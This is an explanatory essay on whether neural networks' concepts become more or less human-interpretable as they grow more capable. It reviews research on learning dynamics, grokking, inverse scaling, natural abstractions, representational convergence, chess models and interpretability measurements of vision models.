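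Suppose that the network learns about only two animals, a canary and a salmon. Both move, breathe, eat and have skin, but only the canary flies and only the salmon swims. The data then contain two patterns. The stronger one, with s = 3, treats both as the same average animal, which moves, breathes, eats, has skin, half flies and half swims. The weaker one, with s = 1, is the contrast between them. It adds half a unit of flying to the canary and takes half a unit away from the salmon. The network's prediction that a salmon flies is therefore

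(shared pattern learned) / 6 − (contrast learned) / 2

which ends at 3/6 − 1/2 = 0. The table shows what happens before then, with τ = 1 and both patterns starting at 0.01.

| Time | Shared pattern | Contrast | "Salmon moves" | "Salmon flies" | "Canary flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
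| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At the start, the network's output for whether a salmon can fly is correctly zero, but only because the network has learned nothing yet. By time 1.5 it has learned what animals are like in general, and the output rises to 0.40. The output falls again once the network learns how the animals differ. Between the start and time 1.5, the total squared error over all the properties falls from 9.9 to 0.7. Training reduces the total error, so it can make one answer worse if others improve by more. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, though nobody has told them so.

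The error comes from the order in which the deep network learns, not from limited capacity. A network with a single layer of weights can represent the same functions but never makes the mistake. When it starts from zero, its patterns all grow at the same relative rate, following s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so the two contributions to "salmon flies" cancel throughout training.

The network's concepts don't get worse either, because both patterns only grow. At time 1.5, the network has a clear concept of an animal and hardly any concept of a fish, so its knowledge is too coarse but not confused. Anyone who knew this could predict its mistakes. The theory therefore predicts that some answers get worse temporarily, without the loss of interpretability that Olah's curve shows.

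Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, looked for the same pattern in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained a tiny one, with a single block of layers, on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". The model first learned which words tend to follow "can" or "has", whatever the subject. It then separated plants from animals, later trees from flowers, and finally one tree from another. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. The model's prediction of "leaves" after "pine has" rose at first, then fell as the model began to separate the pine from the oak.

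The equation was derived for linear networks, but stronger patterns still came earlier and rose more steeply in a transformer. It is less clear whether this holds for a model trained on trillions of words. Jones and McClelland found that the similarities their model learned among its eight plants and animals had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in ten full-sized language models. But this comparison was between finished models, so it doesn't show whether the large ones went through the same errors.

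### Language models during pretraining

Some developers publish copies of a language model saved at intervals during pretraining, the main text-prediction stage. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used 19 such copies of two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, which have about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They tracked 12 properties of words, including part of speech, frequency and whether a word names a person or a place.

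For each property, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear model that predicts the property from the network's activations. They subtracted the score of a second probe trained on arbitrary labels, because a probe can do well just by memorising words. The scores usually rose during training and then levelled off. A confused stage might have made them dip, but mostly they didn't. However, a probe only shows that information about a property is present, so a network that identifies nouns with one clean rule could get the same score as one that uses a hundred overlapping rules.

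Wang and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's training error was to each concept over the course of training. They calculated the error's sensitivity to changes along the probe's directions in activation space, and again subtracted the result for arbitrary labels. This sensitivity first peaked before the probe's score improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. The order is less consistent when measured by cumulative sensitivity, which reached half its total before the fastest improvement for only 4 properties in each model. Sensitivity had more than one peak in about 45% of the combinations of layer and property, so training can affect a concept again after the probe's score has stopped improving.

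One of their results shows how easily a change in answers can be mistaken for a change in concepts. Early in training, a language model's predictions move towards the overall frequency of each word, regardless of context. The match was closest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger, out of 143,000, and then got steadily worse. Probes could still read word frequency from the activations about as well as before, so the models had kept the information but relied on it less. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that they had lost it.

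In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a crosscoder, a tool that describes several saved copies of a model with one shared list of features, to see which features appear, persist or vanish. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form, as in "the keys are" instead of "the keys is".

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on this kind of grammar rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". After 4 billion, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "scientists". By 286 billion, it had one for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", although the model's accuracy had barely changed since 4 billion.

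This looks like steady progress from narrow features to general ones. Bayazit and colleagues also found that features from early copies were generally harder to interpret than later ones, and that many of the uninterpretable ones faded with training. So the left-hand side of Olah's curve seems to be missing across training time. Most of a barely trained language model's parameters are still close to random, so it isn't simple and readable the way linear regression is.

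The closest thing to a dip in this work is in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten most important grammar features for each language and counted how many the languages shared. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared a moderate number after 6 billion training tokens, slightly fewer after 55 billion and many more after 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two points. The model may have built separate rules for each language before merging them, and tests of its answers would have missed this. But the dip is mild, and the evidence for it comes from short lists of features in a single middle layer of three copies of one model.

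*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that the direction representing a feature keeps drifting after the feature's meaning has settled, and stabilises only late in training. A researcher who finds a feature halfway through training and later looks for it in the same direction could wrongly conclude that the model has lost the concept.

### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between memorising the training examples and finding the rule behind them. Suppose a network learns to add hours on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3. There are 144 possible sums, and it trains on 72 of them. It can soon get all 72 right by storing each answer separately, but it will get only about 6 of the other 72 right, which is no better than guessing. If training continues for long enough, accuracy on the unseen sums may suddenly jump to nearly 100%, long after the network has learned all the training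 sums.

A common explanation is that training usually includes a mild penalty on large weights. Storing 72 separate answers takes more total weight than one rule that covers them all, so the penalty slowly favours the rule. Although accuracy jumps suddenly, the circuit that performs the arithmetic forms gradually beforehand, as Wang and colleagues note in reviewing earlier experiments. The circuit affects the model's answers only once it outweighs the stored ones.

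Accuracy in this example stays at one in twelve and then rises, but a measure that takes confidence into account could show a dip. An untrained network that spreads its guesses evenly over the twelve hours has an average error of about 2.5 on the scale normally used in training (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer). If memorising makes it put 99% probability on one arbitrary hour for each unseen sum, its average error rises to about 6.4. It is right as often as before, but when it is wrong, it now gives the right answer a much lower probability.

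Grokking resembles the recovery from Olah's valley. The network relies on memorized examples for a long stretch of training, then learns a crisp concept without growing any larger. Anyone who examined it as soon as it had mastered its training examples would find only memorization, and might wrongly conclude that it was too small to do better. But the network doesn't start with a simpler, clearer concept, so grokking shows a recovery without an earlier decline.

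### Larger models that do worse

The evidence so far follows a single learner over time. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, looked instead for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven of its more than eighty entries won prizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the eleven winning tasks on four versions of Google's model PaLM, the largest of which had about twice as many parameters as any model in the contest. As size increased, scores rose throughout on one task, still fell overall on four, and fell and then rose on the remaining six.

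The proposed explanation for why models get worse before they get better is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but has a different answer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest's results, illustrates this with negated questions. To answer a question about what a beagle is *not*, a model must identify a beagle as a dog and account for the "not". A small model can do neither, so it answers at random. A medium-sized model can do the first but not the second, so it confidently picks the wrong answer. A large enough model does both and answers correctly.

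A little arithmetic shows how this produces a U-shape. Suppose that there are two options, that the model knows the relevant fact for a share k of the questions, and that it takes account of the "not" in a share n of those. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

(1 − k)/2 + kn

A small model with k = 0 scores 50%, a medium-sized one with k = 0.8 and n = 0.1 scores 18%, and a large one with k = 0.95 and n = 0.9 scores 88%. Accuracy falls and then recovers even though both abilities improve throughout, because learning more facts lowers the score whenever n is below one half.

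The table gives PaLM's percentage scores on the six U-shaped tasks. The distractors are Wei and colleagues' suggestions. The last column shows what happened when they gave the lowest-scoring model one solved example that spelled out the reasoning.

| Task | Likely distractor | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Lowest scorer with a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a negated question | Ignore the "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 69.3 |
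| Give a famous quotation a new ending | Recite the original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 90.4 |
| Judge whether an argument is logically valid | Repeat common human errors | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 99.4 |
| Round to significant figures | Count decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 14.2 |
| Judge whether a bet was wise | Look at whether it paid off | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 56.5 |
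| Repeat a text exactly | Produce a likelier text | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 87.4 |

The recovery is often partial. On four of the six tasks, the largest model still scores below the smallest. The smallest model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the others, so the first step in each row combines the effects of size and data.

The logic task shows why a high score from a small model may mean very little. The smallest model scores 100% and the next scores 0%, probably because the correct answer is nearly always the same and the smallest model has a fixed preference for it, while the next has a fixed preference for the other answer. A loss of understanding would be unlikely to cause such a large drop.

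For most of the tasks, the worked example suggests that the dip was in the models' answers rather than in their understanding. The example changes none of the model's parameters, yet it raised the 62B model's score on negated questions from 29.0% to 69.3%. The same example without the reasoning raised it only to 32.7%, so the gain didn't come merely from seeing the format of the task. The model must already have had a usable grasp of negation that it wasn't applying. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the models wrote out their answers when given the reasoning but otherwise only ranked the options.

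Rounding is the exception. The worked example lowered the 62B model's score from 26.8% to 14.2%, and the largest model's from 59.9% to 32.5%. A model that mixed up significant figures with decimal places would have a confused concept in Olah's sense, and one example might not be enough to fix it. But a model that made mistakes while writing out its reasoning would get the same scores.

Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative and didn't test it. Testing models on the distractor task alone wouldn't be conclusive, because skill at that task can also help with the real one, as knowing about beagles does. PaLM dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, so the four tasks on which its scores kept falling are poor evidence of a lasting decline. Even then, adding one solved example without any reasoning to the prompt made the trend flat on one of these tasks and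 U-shaped on the other three.

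## Whether more capable models should converge on human concepts

A model that gets past a confused stage has better concepts, but they needn't be human ones. With more capacity or training, a model can find a better rule for its task, but people may never have used that rule. For Olah's curve to peak near human level, something has to steer models towards concepts that people already have. The natural abstraction hypothesis could explain this. It holds that the world favours certain concepts, so people and capable models should both arrive at them.

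### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who proposed the hypothesis, splits it into three claims, which he calls abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. If X is the full state of the system, Y is something distant and f(X) is the summary, then

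P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

A good summary of one thing contains everything about it that helps predict another. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. A full description of a gas takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity. But once the molecules have bounced around for a while, the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules are enough to summarize it. Wentworth attributes this to chaos, because collisions magnify any small uncertainty about where the molecules are until only the quantities that collisions can't change remain predictable.

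Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that many different kinds of learners will find roughly the same summaries. If abstractability and convergence both hold, capable models would resemble one another, but the models would resemble people only if human-compatibility also holds.

Wentworth planned to simulate physical systems in detail, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether it matches concepts that people recognise. He then planned to train models on the simulations to see whether they learn the same concepts. His eventual goal was a general tool, like a thermometer, for measuring the abstractions in any environment. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved several of his theoretical results but criticised the programme's progress, methods and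 relevance to alignment.

One difficulty is that a summary may have no natural length. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell points out that checking for air currents in the box would improve the predictions a little, even for someone who already knew the gas's three numbers. Another commenter adds that a mind without room for the whole summary has to choose what to keep, and the best choice depends on what it wants. For example, a farmer and a pilot who could each remember only three facts about tomorrow's weather would choose different ones.

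Human-compatibility looks weakest for concepts that depend on human nature. The same commenter expects "tree" to be more natural than "justice", which owes a lot to innate social instincts and their accidental history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects the concepts of advanced AI to be deeply alien, makes a similar distinction in his reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. An AI with no experience of effort might have no concept that corresponds to "easy to understand". Wentworth disagrees, but gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. If Yudkowsky's ordering is correct, a model could be at the peak of Olah's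 curve for physics while still far from it for ethics.

### One set of concepts or several

Maxwell distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the unique version, each phenomenon has one natural set of concepts, which every good learner finds. In the useful version, there are several good sets, but few enough that an AI that learned many of them would probably have learned ours. Maxwell believes only the useful version, partly because cultures and academic fields have such different concepts even though human brains are nearly identical.

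Polynesian navigation is a good test. Kaj Sotala describes it in the same comments, drawing on a 1995 book by Edwin Hutchins. On a voyage between two islands, a traditional navigator imagines a third island and tracks its position against the stars. Sometimes this island doesn't exist, so it can't be a refuge in case of trouble, as some anthropologists thought. The navigators had extreme difficulty seeing what a Western bird's-eye map represented.

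This counts heavily against the unique version, because both groups had human brains and had to get boats across an ocean, yet neither could easily follow the other's concepts. It counts little against the useful version, since both methods work and outsiders eventually learned enough about the Polynesian one to describe it.

Wentworth responds to examples of this kind by saying that people don't all need the same natural concepts. For instance, a tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are roughly discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have subtly different ones. This would explain how people can learn a new word from a few examples, even though countless slightly different meanings would fit the same examples. The imaginary island fits his reply quite well, because it isn't a slightly altered version of anything on a Western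 chart.

But discreteness supports Olah's curve less than uniqueness would. A model with human-level skill might use a different set of good concepts from its human examiners. The examiners could learn these concepts but wouldn't recognise them at first, so interpretability might rise only after some study. Wentworth himself expects AI systems to have some concepts that are unfamiliar to people but that people could use, at least until the hardware can support concepts too large for a human brain.

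### Successive approximations

The 2021 forum post that Hubinger supervised treats the bump in Olah's curve as support for the hypothesis. A very strong form of the hypothesis would in some cases rule out the curve's later fall, but quantum mechanics is a problem for that form. People have poor intuitions about how atoms behave because everyday life gives them almost no experience of it. The post notes that teachers long explained quantum mechanics through wave-particle duality, which combines two familiar pictures. A model that learned physics from measurements of atoms would have little reason to stop at the same compromise.

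One reader of the post suggested that learners approach natural concepts through successive approximations. On this view, ordinary human concepts are the best approximations available to a learner with roughly our abilities and data. A model at that level would use them too, which produces the bump in interpretability. With more data or ability, the best approximation may be very different, as when physicists moved from classical to quantum mechanics, and the model would become harder to interpret.

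A better approximation can require giving up the concepts of an earlier one. Someone who pictures an electron as a tiny planet can't get to quantum mechanics by measuring its orbit more precisely, because an electron has no definite orbit. But Newton's laws still work very well for planets. So we might expect models past human level to lose familiar concepts suddenly in some domains and hardly at all in others. A learner could also become confused while moving between two approximations. Wave-particle duality, for example, resembles the children's "dual Earth", which includes both a flat Earth and a round one.

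However, this account is compatible with almost any curve, because a model whose concepts differ from ours can be said to have reached a different approximation. Testing the account would require specifying in advance which concepts are best for a given amount of data and computing power, which nobody can yet do for most domains.

### Whether networks converge on one another

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. The second reason closely matches Olah's capacity explanation, since two networks that are too small for the best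 solution may learn different makeshift ones.

Their theoretical argument concerns a simplified learner that judges which observations tend to occur together. After ideal training, the similarity between its representations of a and b is

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

If sleds are ten times as likely near snow as in general, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, whether the learner sees photographs or reads words, so the two learners end up with the same similarities. But the proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that either one identifies the event. In reality, "a sled in the snow" describes thousands of photographs, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech.

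To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models, but even the highest-scoring pairs of models shared only about 16% of neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. Weak models might differ more because they are confused in different ways, but they could also differ without being confused.

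*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrows the claim considerably by showing that large networks can appear similar just because they are large. On some measures, wider layers get higher scores even when their contents are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring what scores came up by chance. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better models are more alike in which things they place close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements are more alike.

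Even agreement about neighbours may be crude. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the agreement score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. With more cars available, a vision model might choose one in the same pose, while a language model might choose a caption that names the same make. Both are sensible ways to group cars, which favours the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis over the unique one.

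Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, their measurements on ImageNet photographs show that detail alone doesn't explain the gap. Within a category, vision and language models agreed about image similarities 77–85% as well as vision models agreed with one another. The figure was about 84% for the averages of whole categories, but only 51–58% when all pairs of images were ranked together.

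It is also unclear whether the trend continues as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, similarity to vision models levelled off as scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with similarity. However, they used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, as Huh and colleagues had, so their results support the trend only for broad similarities.

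Captions can distort a comparison between model sizes as well. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as an incomplete description of a scene and shows that

measured similarity = underlying similarity × image reliability × caption reliability

An underlying similarity of 0.5 is measured as only 0.3 when the image is perfectly reliable and a single caption has a reliability of 0.6. In the Pythia family of language models, measured similarity to a vision model fell as the models grew, largely because caption reliability fell. The larger models' representations depended more on which caption of a scene they read. A researcher looking for Olah's valley could easily have mistaken the drop in measured similarity for a decline in the models' concepts. After the correction for reliability, the trend with model size differed between Kutlu's two datasets.

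Even if networks converge with one another, their shared concepts could be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state responds to snakes and occasionally to coiled ropes, it might mean "snake" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might mean "snake or coiled rope" and always be correct. Two networks could match perfectly on this state, and we still wouldn't know which meaning is correct. Similarly, image classifiers that all rely on texture would resemble one another more than they resemble people, who rely on shape.

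Models could also resemble people because they learned from people. Maxwell observes that a model trained to predict English captions has to learn the concepts English speakers use. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which is that AI developers often set out to imitate human reasoning. Human concepts in a language model are therefore weak evidence that the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts. A model trained without human examples would be a better test.

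### Telling alien concepts from confused ones

Zero would have been alien, in Olah's sense, to cultures that had no concept of it, but they could have learned it, and it would have worked wherever they used it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "alien" more narrowly, for machine concepts that nobody could effectively translate into human terms. They conjecture that few such concepts, if any, matter to how AI systems behave. They offer no argument for this, but say that research into the workings of neural networks can't succeed without some version of the conjecture.

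Three questions help separate alien concepts, in Olah's broader sense, from confused ones: Does the concept predict well in familiar cases? Does it still predict well in new ones? Can people learn it? The table applies these questions to four examples, two of them from the section on capacity.

| Concept | Works in familiar cases | Works in new cases | People can learn it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
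| Zero, for a culture without it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alien |
| The full genetic pattern shared by a kind of tree | Yes | Yes | No, it is too long | Alien |
| Judging how deeply a list is nested by averaging its brackets | Mostly | No, it fails on long lists | Yes | Confused |
| A list of patches for predicting a landing light | Mostly | No, it fails when habits change | Only by memorising it | Confused |

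Testing concepts on new cases distinguishes the alien ones from the confused ones, while testing whether people can learn them doesn't. The bracket rule is easy to teach but wrong. In Wentworth's tree example, people can refer to the shared genetic pattern and reason about it, but nobody can hold the whole sequence in mind. Failure to teach a concept is therefore weak evidence that it is confused. Success is more informative if students can correctly apply the concept to cases unlike those in their lessons, since copying the model's mistakes would show only that they had learned its rule.

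The new cases also have to be fair, since a good chess concept can be useless in draughts. Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row at the start, is a more reasonable test because the rules are otherwise almost the same, but memorised openings no longer help.

### Two studies of chess

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained probes on its activations to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). The probes' accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, not much better than guessing. They conclude that the model's representations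 become increasingly alien as it computes a move.

But these concepts may be harder to find in the deeper layers because the model has already used them. It could use control of the centre to evaluate a move and then keep only the evaluation. Early layers are also close to the description of the board, so a probe there might compute the concept from the positions of the pieces even if the model never uses it. A low score in a deep layer shows that the probe couldn't find a human concept there, but not that the model has a different concept in its place, let alone a better one.

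The layers also all belong to the same model, so the decline doesn't show how concepts change as chess models get stronger.

Lomasov and colleagues next took probes trained on standard chess and applied them to 240 Chess960 positions that experts had chosen and labelled. These are the results for their most accurate type of probe:

| Human concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
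| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

They describe the drop as 10–20%, but across all three types of probe it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They take it as a sign that the model memorised patterns instead of understanding principles. That may be part of the explanation, but the probes were also trained only on standard positions, so some of the drop could come from the probes. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did no better, though there were only 40 positions for each concept, which is little training data. Control of the centre, which means the same thing in standard chess and Chess960, had the smallest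 drop with every type of probe.

The model's play is stronger evidence of confusion. Its rating is about 2750 in standard chess, but its play falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. Whatever its deeper layers contain works much better in familiar positions than in new ones, which by the test above looks more like confusion than like the alien concepts Lomasov and colleagues describe. But we can't tell from the rating which concepts fail, and some may be good ones that the rest of the model uses badly.

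AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess program, is a better place to look for alien concepts because it learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for directions that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse ones, in a 2025 study whose method Lomasov and colleagues adapted. They kept concepts that seemed new compared with human games and that they could teach to another network. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, and all four did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

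The grandmasters' improvement supports Olah's guess that superhuman game-playing programs have useful concepts that people lack but can learn. But there were only four players, and practice may explain some of it. The new puzzles illustrated the same concepts as the lessons, so they weren't a demanding test of unfamiliar cases. Because the researchers had already discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to a network, the grandmasters' success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could learn.

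## What vision models show

Olah's curve began with image classifiers. Other researchers have since measured hundreds of them, mostly without the curve in mind, and their results can be compared with his drawing.

Olah's informal list of image models, which got harder to understand and then easier, ends with InceptionV1, a 2014 network better known as GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was the oldest model in the first large study of the question, so that study starts roughly where Olah's list ends.

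### Predicting what a unit responds to

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images from the web. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would score 50%.

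Participants scored about 80% with every network, and no network did better than GoogLeNet. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. (A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.) Most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understood all nine networks, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, and scores dropped sharply. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but they had a poor idea of how it responded to other images.

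Participants can also answer correctly without knowing what the unit detects, by ruling out an image that resembles the weakly activating examples. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer. The 2023 study had ranked ResNet-50 above that transformer, by 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its own baseline. Gaps of a few points in the original ranking therefore mean very little.

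Human studies are too expensive to repeat on hundreds of networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by measuring how similar the images look. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for individual units. The researchers then ran it on 835 networks with more than 70 million units in total.

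GoogLeNet had the highest interpretability score of the 835 networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the variation came from each network's least interpretable units. We would expect this if networks differ mainly in how many of their units mix unrelated features, as superposition predicts. The program is also given the weakly activating examples, so it can use the same loophole as the participants.

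The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while its accuracy rose. They tentatively suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue that helps it guess "fish", and later replaces them with more complicated ones that are harder to interpret.

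### Newer networks and better units

Colin and colleagues designed a test without the loophole. They also switched from testing single neurons to testing features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature should stand for one thing. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with heat maps showing where. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in words.

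The study compared two transformers trained on labelled photographs with four foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and the two DINO models learned from images alone. All the models except ViT-S are similar in size.

| Model | Training | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Participants' confidence (out of 5) |
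|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Even the small model trained on labelled images beat all four foundation models on both tests. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it was the model on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least about what they were looking at.

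Colin and colleagues studied six models, which is too few to support their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to capability. The correlations between their three interpretability scores and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and those with performance on a test of dividing a scene into its parts ranged from −0.54 to −0.77. None of these was statistically significant, but a real and fairly strong tradeoff could easily produce them. The correlations were close to zero only on a third test, which involved telling which image patches belong to the same object.

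They suggest that foundation models may have "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would put the models on the final descent of Olah's curve. But a more ordinary explanation fits their data. The less interpretable models had features spread over large areas of the image, and the correlation between how concentrated a model's features were and its clicking score was 0.91. A feature that responds to an animal and half the field behind it may just be hard to point at, without being superhuman or confused. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2.

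Some measurements support the rising part of Olah's curve. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collected the image patches that most activated each neuron in a network's second-to-last layer and compared them using a model such as CLIP. A neuron counts as clear if its patches resemble one another, and as polysemantic if they fall into separate groups. In user studies, these measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74.

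Smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable than larger ones. ResNet18, which has a narrow final layer, had more polysemantic neurons. A version of ResNet50 trained with a longer recipe had clearer neurons than the original. Vision transformers had poor interpretability despite being more recent.

This finding and the downward trend across 835 networks could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Stronger convolutional networks might be more interpretable, while a shift to less interpretable designs causes the overall decline. The two studies also covered different layers. Dreyer and colleagues examined only the layer just before the answer, where we would expect a more accurate classifier to have cleaner categories.

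### Which image looks closer to the original

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) found that networks' resemblance to people peaks, but at a point that fits poorly with Olah's view. The paper used a dataset in which people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, for example one blurred and one with its colours shifted, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. A network's choice is the copy whose activations differ less from the original's. Because people disagree with one another, the highest possible score is 73.9. An untrained network gets 64.3.

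Perceptual scores rose with ImageNet accuracy at first, then fell. Among standard networks of different depths, a six-layer ResNet scored highest, at 69.1. ResNet-18 scored 68.5 with 52.0% accuracy, and EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2 with 66.3% accuracy. Beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score was −0.84. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 had about the same perceptual score, although their accuracies were 45 percentage points apart.

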